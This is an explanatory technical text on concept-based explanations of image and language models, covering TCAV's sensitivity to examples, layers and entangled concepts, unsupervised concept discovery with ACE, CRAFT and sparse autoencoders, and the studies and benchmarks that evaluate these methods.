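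The source of the images also affects Network Dissection, which names individual filters. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 filters using both ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of them received very different names. One was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Its scores were only 0.07 and 0.17, so it detected neither well. The method can name a filter only after something in its example images, and the two datasets contain different things. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

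Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the network's training data, which makes sense if the engineer wants to know how the network treats its usual inputs. But such examples will also share the training data's correlations, such as the one between foxes and fields. To isolate the fox concept, the engineer needs examples without this correlation, and should test the vector under conditions missing from the examples.

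### Which negative images

The negative examples can matter as much as the positive ones. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, then used 70 images per concept to fit vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The vectors were 50% to 65% accurate with random images as negatives, and 60% to 75% accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

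Accuracy improved, but the vector for regular vessels now had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vessels and of zero or less with every other concept. Concepts with opposite meanings should not be each other's closest match. The pattern disappeared with random negative images, so Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arose because the two concepts used the same negative images.

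Shared negatives alone can make two concept vectors similar. Suppose the average activations for regular, irregular and absent vessels are equally far apart, forming an equilateral triangle. If the vectors for regular and irregular vessels are differences of means that both use images without visible vessels as negatives, they start at the same corner, 60 degrees apart, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. They overlap because both partly encode the presence of visible vessels. To isolate irregularity, the engineer could use images of regular vessels as the negatives, as in Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs.

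The TCAV scores showed no sign of a problem. Irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers whichever set of negatives was used. An engineer who checked only whether the scores made medical sense would have accepted both sets of vectors. Nicolson and colleagues still conclude that neither set can give meaningful scores for the medical concepts, because one was inaccurate and the other seemed to represent the wrong thing.

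### How many images and how many runs

Even with the same images, two training runs can give different vectors. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, measured this in three object detectors and three image classifiers. They trained each vector 15 times from different starting conditions and defined

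stability = separability × consistency

Separability is the average F1 score for telling the concept from the other concepts tested, and consistency is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from different runs. Both factors are necessary because a method can produce nearly the same vector every time even if that vector doesn't separate the concept from the others.

They compared three kinds of vector. A standard TCAV vector has a weight for every channel at every position. Averaging the activations over positions leaves one weight per channel, as in Net2Vec, while averaging over channels leaves one weight per position. These are the results for the earliest layer they tested in YOLOv5:

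| Weights | Consistency | Separability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| One per position | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| One per channel and position | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Using one weight per channel gave the best overall stability in all six networks, and it leaves far fewer weights to learn from the same images. This result fits the idea that networks encode concepts mainly in combinations of channels. With one weight per position, vectors in one late layer of ResNet-50 were very similar to one another (consistency 0.95) but separated the concept poorly (separability 0.36).

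Stability improved with the number of concept images, but 80 were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore recommend at least 40 to 60. For the detectors, they pasted cut-out heads, legs and torsos onto random noise, so ordinary street scenes may need more images. Even if repeated runs give highly consistent vectors, a different collection of photographs could give a different vector, and the comparison of ADE20k with Pascal suggests that it often would.

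The random images that TCAV uses as negative examples are another source of variation. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) studies this variation with the concept images held fixed. It proves that when a vector is learned by logistic regression, the sum of the variances of its weights falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. The proof assumes, among other things, that some random images lie in every direction from the average concept image.

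Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments with 10 to 300 random images confirmed the pattern for several kinds of classifier and data. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling, even while the vectors kept becoming more stable. They attribute this to images whose derivative along the concept vector is close to zero. A tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of that derivative, and the TCAV score depends only on the signs.

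A simple model by Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, makes this precise. For a single image, let μ be the derivative along the vector that unlimited examples would give. The measured derivative *S* varies around μ with variance σ²/*N*, following a normal distribution. The chance that it is positive is

P(*S* > 0) = Φ(√*N* · μ/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If μ is 0, the sign is a coin toss however large *N* is. If μ is 0.1σ, the sign is positive in 69% of runs with 25 random images, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. The scores for weak concepts therefore settle down slowly, and those for neutral concepts may never do so.

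Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting a fixed number of random images over several runs and averaging the TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues object that this makes each run's vector less accurate. They propose using all the images for one vector and replacing the yes-or-no vote with a smooth score, Φ(√*N* · *S*/σ). This is the probability that μ is positive given the measurement, assuming all values of μ were equally likely beforehand. The table applies their formulas to one image and 400 random examples.

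| Method | Weak effect (μ = 0.1σ): mean | Weak effect: variance | No effect: mean | No effect: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no vote, one vector from 400 images | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Average of 16 votes, 25 images each | 0.69 | 0.013 | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| Smooth score, one vector from 400 images | 0.92 | 0.017 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

Splitting gives the most stable score of the three, though it makes a real but weak effect look almost neutral. A flatter version of the smooth score has the same mean as the 16 votes and over a third less variance in both cases, so under this model there is little reason to split. This advantage depends on the errors being roughly normal and on a good estimate of σ for every image.

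Even with the smooth score, TCAV doesn't measure how strong an effect is, because the score approaches 1 as *N* grows for any positive derivative, however small. Using more random images also can't correct a poor choice of concept images, a problem neither analysis considers in the example above.

### Which layer

TCAV tests one layer at a time, but engineers usually want to draw a conclusion about the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues therefore asked whether vectors from two layers can have the same effect. Let *f* be the part of the network that turns the activations *a*₁ of one layer into the activations *a*₂ of a later one. The vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ are consistent if, for every image,

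*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂

They prove that this is possible only if *f* is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period *v*₁. Networks are unlikely to have this form. For example, many replace negative activations with 0. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves it at 0, so no single *v*₂ can match both changes.

This was tested in ResNet-50 by measuring the distance between the two sides of the equation for "striped". The distance was smaller than for random vectors, but it didn't reach zero even when *v*₂ was adjusted to minimize it.

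This failure is hardly surprising, because the definition is so strict. TCAV scores can also contradict one another, which matters more in practice. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with Elements, a dataset of simple shapes for which they decided what each class depends on. For the class "solid red squares", crosses appeared to count in favour of the class in one layer and against it in another. Vectors for shapes had an accuracy above 93% in every layer, so neither result could be rejected for low accuracy.

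Similarly, in tests with ImageNet photographs, the concept "striped" appeared to increase ResNet-50's predictions of both tigers and leopards in a late layer, although leopards have spots. Tests in earlier layers suggested no sensitivity to the concept, even though the vectors were more than 96% accurate in every layer. The layer's position may explain part of the difference, since TCAV scores tend towards 0 or 1 near the output.

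To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a layer consistency score. If *p* is the share of layers in which a concept scores higher than random vectors, the consistency score is |2(*p* − 0.5)|. It is 1 when all layers agree, 0.5 when three out of four do, and 0 when they are evenly split. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of 16 concepts and 6 classes from ImageNet. If a coin toss decided the direction in each of four layers, the average would be 0.375. Layers therefore usually agree, but 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower.

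Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors for several layers, which can reveal a conflict between layers but not resolve it. In the melanoma network, the vector from one layer suggested that a ruler in the photograph makes a melanoma prediction more likely, and the vector from a later layer suggested the opposite. The accuracy of the two vectors differed by less than 1%, and Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers. Adding rulers to a few photographs would show whether the output changes and, if so, which layer's result is correct.

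### Entangled concepts

A vector labelled "red" may also encode another concept. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector for "red" entangled with "triangle" if every image with a triangle lies further along the vector than every image without one.

In one experiment, networks were trained on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, colours and shapes were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours. In the third, red and triangles always appeared together. The similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the third it was almost as high as the similarity between two vectors for the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so a vector for "red" also partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

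Suppose a layer has one filter for red and one for triangles, each with an activation of 1 or 0. The output for "triangle" depends only on the triangle filter, so its derivative along a vector is the vector's second entry. The table shows the vectors for "red" that two methods learn from different sets of examples. One method takes the difference between the two groups' means, and the other maximises the margin between the groups.

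| Red triangles | Red squares | Green triangles | Green squares | Difference of means | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the first row, red appears to raise the triangle output whichever method the engineer uses. In the second row, it still appears to do so with the difference of means. The output's derivative along that vector is 0.6 for every image, so "red" would have the maximum TCAV score of 1. The vector for "triangle" is (0.6, 1), so triangles likewise appear to raise an output that depends only on red. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.88, although the network represents the two concepts completely separately.

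The maximum-margin classifier needs only one red square and one green triangle to get this right, but that doesn't make it the better method in general. In the earlier example with wheels and asphalt, the ordinary classifier pointed the wrong way. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means when the vectors themselves need to be stable, because it is fast and varies little between runs, though its vectors can still be wrong. Balancing the examples, as in the last row, solves the problem here for both methods.

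Nicolson and colleagues found the same kind of result in a trained network. When only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for "striped triangles", a class defined only by stripes and shape. They consider this score misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles among the test images, whatever their colour. The network therefore doesn't need red, but it might still use red as additional evidence for a triangle, since only triangles were red in its training images. Recolouring some shapes and comparing the outputs would show whether it does.

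One recommendation is to compare the vectors of related concepts before interpreting any TCAV score. For instance, vectors for opposites shouldn't be unusually similar. If the vectors for "red" and "triangle" overlap, an engineer can test the "red" vector on red squares and green triangles, which each show only one of the two concepts.

### Where the concept appears

A standard TCAV vector has separate weights for every position, so it can encode "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues call a vector spatially dependent if every image with the concept in one location lies further along the vector than every image with the concept in another location.

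The spatial norm, which is the length of a concept vector's weights at each position, shows where the vector can affect the TCAV score. If the weights are (3, 4) at one position and (0, 0) at another, the norms are 5 and 0, and only the first position can affect the score. When the examples showed stripes only on one side, the norms were high on that side. When the stripes could be anywhere, the norms were even on average, although individual vectors could still have higher norms at some positions. A norm has no sign, so a high value may also mark a place where the concept counts against the label.

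Position affected the TCAV scores too. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vector for stripes on the left had a high score, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors. The difference was correct here because the class depends on position. An engineer can use such pairs of vectors to test, for instance, whether a detector treats pedestrians at the edge of the road differently from those in the middle.

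In the melanoma study, the vector for "dark borders" had high norms mainly along the top of the image. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the examples were lopsided, so they flipped them at random and retrained the vector. It became more accurate, but its norms hardly changed, so the network itself may represent the borders unevenly. Averaging the activations over positions, as Mikriukov and colleagues recommend for stability, prevents the vector from varying by position, but it also makes it impossible to discover whether position matters.

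### Which concepts to include

An explanation can include only concepts the engineer has tested. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked whether these concepts are easier to recognise than the classes they are meant to explain. They trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the features of a ResNet18 and scored them with average precision, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts, but 37.5% for the classes of the scene network. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

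They also examined explanations from a method that represents each class as a weighted sum of concept vectors. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and its five most important concepts all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

A concept can be harder to learn than the class and still be part of a correct explanation, because a network can combine several unreliable clues. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A linear classifier on a whole image may also miss a small tap that the network detects in one corner. Ramaswamy and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that a concept must be easier to learn than the class for the explanation to be correct. Still, when a concept scores only a few per cent, there is little evidence that the network recognises it, and the engineer should leave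 it out or find better examples.

Testing more concepts also makes more work for the reader. In a study of 125 people recruited online, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked some participants to mark which concepts appeared in an image and then guess which of four classes the network had chosen. Other participants saw only example images from each class.

| Explanation | Concepts correctly spotted | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
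|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The concepts gave little or no advantage over example images, which took less time. The differences in correct guesses were small compared with the variation between participants, whose scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

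When asked their preference, 82% of the participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore propose 32 as an upper limit. But people already spotted fewer concepts with 16 than with 8, so the decline starts before 32. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault may accept a longer list. The results are a good reason to test many concepts and report few, provided the engineer explains how they chose which to report.

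### Testing against a known answer

Repeating a measurement shows whether it is stable, but checking whether it is right requires cases where researchers know the answer. The Elements dataset provides some because its classes depend on known shapes and textures, though a network can still learn an unintended shortcut.

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, propose three measures for real photographs, which test whether the explanation gives each concept the right importance, whether the concept is present in the image, and whether its heatmap marks the right place. They applied the measures to post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which compute concept scores from a trained network and use them to predict the class. In many cases, the concepts that mattered most to the prediction were not in the image. When the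 concepts were present, their heatmaps often covered the whole object or the wrong part of it.

These warnings are especially useful to an engineer who wants to know where a network found a concept. The importance measure is harder to interpret. According to the survey *xAI-CV* (2025), it uses cosine similarity to compare the learned weights with weights supplied by people. A network that relies on collars to recognise hair colour would score badly even if the explanation described it perfectly. A low score could therefore mean either that the explanation is inaccurate or that the network reasons differently from people.

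### Language models

For language models, Wenkmann and Garreau used lists of adjectives to define the concepts "positive", "negative" and "neutral". They fitted vectors in a version of BERT that classifies film reviews and in SmolLM2, a small model that generates text. The variance again fell roughly in proportion to 1/*N*. But a stable vector may still capture something specific to its examples rather than the concept itself. If a researcher learns a vector for deception from statements that a model was instructed to falsify, the vector may detect the instruction instead of the deception. More statements of the same kind would make the vector more stable without correcting this. It is better to test the vector on a kind of deception that the examples don't include, and on honest answers to similar instructions.

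## Finding concepts nobody specified

Every test described so far requires someone to think of the concept first. An engineer who suspects that a network recognises foxes by the fields around them can collect photographs of fields and train a vector. If the network relies on a photographer's watermark instead, the engineer has no reason to test for it, and the results for other concepts may all look fine.

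### A cue the user doesn't suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can warn users of a spurious correlation they don't already know about. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They gave the training images of one class a cue unrelated to the task: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

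To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if the prediction switched in more than 85% of cases, and normal if it switched in less than 10% for every cue and class.

The researchers tested TCAV on the hand X-rays using the cues and six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, as concepts. When they tested for the cues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand, as an engineer who did not suspect a cue would, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly.

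This result is partly to be expected, because TCAV tests each concept separately and can't measure a cue that nobody tests. But the cue could still have affected the scores for other concepts. For example, a network that reads a patient's age from a tag might depend less on finger joints, but the scores gave no clear sign of this. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were the same. However, the researchers had normal networks for comparison, and an engineer without them would have even less evidence of the cue.

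They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge a dog classifier. Participants saw its predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated whether they would recommend using the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
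|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, TCAV and saliency maps may have made people more hesitant, since their median rating fell from 4 for the normal network to 3 for the faulty one. But 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop anyone from using the network.

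The experiment covered only image classifiers with artificial cues, each tied to a single class, so it doesn't show how often explanations miss natural biases. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

### Clustering pieces of images

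With unsupervised methods, the engineer doesn't need a suspicion to start from. An early example is ACE, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied to 100 of the classes in ImageNet. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Take 50 images of the class and divide each into patches of similar colour and texture. Do this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 patches per image, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
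2. Enlarge every patch to the size of a normal image, pass it through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Group patches with similar activations using k-means, which assigns each patch to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. Discard patches that lie far from their centre.
4. Treat each cluster as the example set for a concept and compute its TCAV score for the class.

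The clusters were easy to recognise. Thirty participants asked to find the odd one out among six images were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by people.

ACE also found links that an engineer might not have thought to test. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected. They then pasted patches from each class's four most important concepts at random onto blank images. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the right class, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The network can therefore recognise some classes from fragments, without the object's overall shape.

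Whether ACE can find a hidden cue depends on its first step, dividing images into patches. Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of doing this on their own examples. The methods gave the hospital tag its own patch in only 25% of the images tested, and they were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. A blurred background has no outline to separate it from the rest of the image, so ACE has little chance of finding it.

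Rare cues are also easy to miss. In the earlier melanoma experiment, 1% of the melanoma photographs had a timestamp. A random sample of 50 of these photographs has a 61% chance of containing no timestamps and a 9% chance of containing two or more. If only one photograph in the sample has a timestamp, the step that removes outliers may discard it.

The result also depends on settings the user chooses. By default, *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 clusters per class and takes activations from a much earlier layer than Ghorbani and colleagues did, but users can change both. ACE is still used as a test case. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces ACE's concept vectors with ones that are faster to compute and reports similar explanations.

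### Splitting activations into directions

K-means puts each patch in exactly one cluster, even if the patch shows both a fox and grass. Matrix factorization lets it contain some of each:

*A* ≈ *U V*, or activations ≈ coefficients × concept directions

Each row of *A* holds the activations of one piece of an image, each row of *V* is a concept direction, and *U* records how much of each direction each piece contains. For a single piece, *a* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *uᵣvᵣ*, where *r* is the number of concepts. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that k-means is also a kind of matrix factorization. For each piece, one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0.

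In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) use a version in which no entry of *U* or *V* can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. They collect images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because an analysis limited to correct predictions could miss the biases behind the mistakes. They cut random rectangles from the images instead of tracing patches, so they don't need to fill the area around each patch with an artificial colour. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that this filling can bias ACE's concepts. CRAFT then averages each rectangle's activations over all positions and chooses *U* and *V* to minimise the squared difference between *A* and *UV*.

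If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of rectangles where the concept is strongest and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts, much as the clusters of local vectors split "car" by distance.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each coefficient by a random number *M* between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and observes how the class score *Y* varies. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index:

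*Sᵢ* = E[ Var(*Y* | all *M* except *Mᵢ*) ] / Var(*Y*)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when all the other concepts are held fixed. If *Y* = 3*M*₁ + *M*₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. They would be the same for *Y* = 3*M*₁ − *M*₂, because the index measures only the size of an effect. The TCAV score gives the direction but not the size, so an engineer looking for a bias needs both.

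In one example from Fel and colleagues, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT attributed this mainly to two concepts, which they interpreted as dirt and ski pants. Both often appear in photographs of people shovelling.

They also tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images. Each score below is the accuracy of people who had seen explanations divided by the accuracy of people who had seen none, so 1 means no benefit.

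| Explanation | Husky or wolf (biased network) | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with maps of where each concept appears | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the biased network, people who used the full version of CRAFT predicted about 94% of its answers correctly, compared with 62% for people without explanations. This is more encouraging than what Adebayo and colleagues found, but the task was easier in one respect, because participants only had to learn what predicts the network's answers. Participants in their study had to decide whether a network was fit for use. No method helped with the two kinds of fox, where the network's mistakes were complex.

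### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also writes activations as sums of directions, but it usually has many more directions than the layer has channels. A penalty ensures that only a few directions are active at a time. Researchers use this method mostly on language models, where one autoencoder can have a million directions.

In a basic version, an encoder computes the coefficients *u* from the activations *a*, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild them:

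*u* = max(0, *Ea* + *b*),  *â* = Σ *uᵢvᵢ* + *c*

The maximum applies to each entry separately. Training adjusts the matrix *E*, the offsets *b* and *c* and the directions *vᵢ* to minimise

|*a* − *â*|² + λ Σ *uᵢ*

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes active directions, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by lengthening them and shrinking the coefficients.

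The sparsity penalty reflects an assumption that each input involves only a few of the many concepts the network has learned. If so, a sparse description may recover those concepts. But a description can also be sparse because it merges concepts that usually appear together.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a layer has one filter for fur and one for grass, and three pieces of photographs of foxes in fields produce these activations:

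| Piece | Activations (fur, grass) | Coefficients for directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Coefficients for directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fox | (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Mostly grass | (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Both | (3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

Both pairs of directions reproduce all the activations exactly. The first pair separates fur from grass, while the second gives the concepts "fox with some grass" and "grass with some fox". More generally, *UV* = (*UR*⁻¹)(*RV*) for any invertible matrix *R*, so a factorization is never unique without further requirements. Ruling out negative numbers excludes many alternatives, but it allows both pairs in this example.

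A sparsity penalty is lower for the mixed pair. After scaling all directions to length 1, the coefficients add up to 8.9 for the mixed pair and 12 for the first pair. Minimizing the penalty therefore merges fur and grass because they always appear together in these images, even though the network has a separate filter for each.

Different data can reverse this. If the data included a piece showing a fox on a road, with activations (2, 0), the mixed pair would need coefficients of 4/3 and −2/3 to reproduce it. Negative coefficients aren't allowed, so the mixed pair would no longer fit, while the separate pair still would.

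The number of directions also affects the result. If the engineer asks for only one, the best fit to the original three pieces is (1, 1), which merges fur and grass completely. With three, each piece can have its own direction, and the coefficients add up to 8.7, slightly less than for the mixed pair. The network is the same in every case, so an engineer who finds a "fox in grass" direction can't conclude from this alone that the network fails to separate fur and grass.

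### When discovery has a unique answer

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask which assumptions would remove this ambiguity. They suppose that a number of hidden factors *z*, such as an object's colour and size, determine each image, and that the layer encodes them linearly as *e* = *Dz*. A discovery method produces a matrix *M* whose rows are concept directions. It identifies the factors if

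*Me* = *PSz*

where *P* can only change their order and *S* can only rescale them. Each discovered concept then corresponds to exactly one factor. The table shows when four methods are guaranteed to achieve this.

| Method | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | The factors are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie along orthogonal directions in the layer |
| Independent component analysis | The factors are statistically independent, and at most one has a normal distribution |
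| Disjoint mechanisms | Each factor affects different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | The factors' effects on the pixels are orthogonal, and the relative sizes of these effects vary between images |

The last two methods also require that the network respond only to changes in the factors, but they allow the factors to be correlated. For instance, fur and grass occupy different pixels, so the third method could separate them even if every fox stood in a field. It couldn't separate a fox's colour from its shape, because both affect the same pixels.

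The fourth method's extra condition excludes cases like a sky that always changes as a whole. Leemann and colleagues point out that one could divide such a sky into left and right halves or upper and lower halves, and nothing in the images would favour either choice.

They also trained a classifier on pictures of simple shapes with six known factors and measured how well each method recovered them, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the factors were independent, independent component analysis scored 0.65 and disjoint mechanisms scored 0.37. With correlated factors, disjoint mechanisms did better, scoring 0.39 to 0.44, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for independent component analysis. The best method therefore depends on whether the factors are correlated, which an engineer usually doesn't know, and even the best one was far from perfect.

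Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real images rarely meet the requirements exactly. Even when they do, the guarantee is about the factors that produced the images. A factor can be present in the layer and correctly identified without affecting the network's output.

### Who names the concepts?

A discovered concept is only a direction or a group of images, so someone has to work out what it represents. In Ghorbani and colleagues' study, 30 people described each of ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Examples collected for "face" would differ from those collected for "person", and a vector learned from the "face" examples could fail on a person seen from behind even if the original direction didn't.

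Software can suggest names. Lee and colleagues describe two such tools for single filters in their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. CLIP-Dissect takes the images that activate a filter most and finds the best match among 20,000 common English words, using a model that places images and text in the same vector space. MILAN chooses the description *d* that maximises

log P(*d* | *E*) − log P(*d*)

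where *E* is the set of image regions that activate the filter most. Subtracting log P(*d*) prevents the method from choosing a description such as "an object", which is likely for any set of images.

Both tools depend on models trained on images paired with text, so they bring in human judgement indirectly. They also rely on the strongest activations, so if a direction responds strongly to foxes and weakly to brick walls, its top images may show only foxes.

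### Sparse autoencoders against supervised classifiers

Two studies of language models compared sparse autoencoders with supervised methods. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used 500 concepts taken from automatic descriptions of autoencoder directions. For each concept, a language model generated 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

They measured how well each method detected the concept in new text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also added each method's direction to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to steer these models towards the concept. Another language model then scored the steered models' outputs from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

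| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder direction chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe detected concepts far better than the autoencoder directions chosen by their descriptions. But choosing directions with labelled examples closed about nine tenths of the gap, so much of the problem was probably that the descriptions were wrong or too vague. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic descriptions partly explain the poor results. Simple word counts also worked well, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to detect.

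For steering, the autoencoder did better than the linear probe, even though the probe was excellent at detecting concepts. The difference of means did better than both, which fits Pahde and colleagues' argument that the best detector of a concept can point in the wrong direction. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, far higher than any of these methods.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend sparse autoencoders. They used a supervised procedure to select and label the directions, and achieved steering scores close to those of LoRA, which retrains a model by adding a small number of weights. LoRA averaged 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' tests, so this is a large improvement for sparse autoencoders. The result suggests that the dictionaries contain useful directions, but that finding the right one may require labelled examples.

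Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested concept detection on 113 datasets, in tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained probes on the autoencoder coefficients that differed most between positive and negative examples, and compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the original activations.

To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measured its performance on test data. The autoencoder probes won on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance. The probes also gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. When the test text differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language, they often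 did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

The encoder computes its coefficients from the same activations, so they could only make the concept easier to learn, and on average they didn't.

These comparisons mostly concern concepts that someone had already specified and labelled, which gives supervised methods an advantage. A fairer test of discovery is whether autoencoders reveal unexpected problems. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders could help identify misleading correlations and faulty datasets, but that simpler methods achieved similar results. Autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks, and these results from text may not carry over to image networks. An engineer working with images can at least train the autoencoder twice from different random starting points and check which directions appear both times.

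### Combining discovery with a test

A discovery method can propose a concept, and a supervised method can then test it. Leemann and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that classified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. A discovered concept that looked like "darkness" contributed to the mistake, and most of the jack-o'-lanterns in the dataset had dark backgrounds.

"Darkness" is still a guess, because photographs of jack-o'-lanterns also share glowing lights and the colour orange. The engineer can build a separate example set for each possibility, such as dark scenes without lights and glowing lights in bright rooms. If the vector for "dark scene" and the discovered direction rank new photographs in the same order, the name is probably right. Comparing the rankings is safer than relying on the angle between the vector and the direction.

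The engineer then needs to intervene to find out whether the network uses darkness. They could darken daytime photographs of traffic lights, brighten night-time ones and see whether the score for "jack-o'-lantern" changes. These photographs should be new, because the discovery method picked darkness for its prominence in the original ones.

New photographs matter even more when there are many candidate concepts. Ten clusters for each of 100 classes give 1,000 concepts to test. At the usual significance level of 5%, about 50 of them would pass the test even if none had any effect.

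To find cues that discovery methods tend to miss, the engineer can alter the images directly instead of using a concept vector. They could apply a standard list of changes, such as blurring the background, adding text or changing the brightness, and count how often each one switches the prediction to a particular class. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of count to confirm that their networks had learned the cues, including the blur that TCAV failed to detect.
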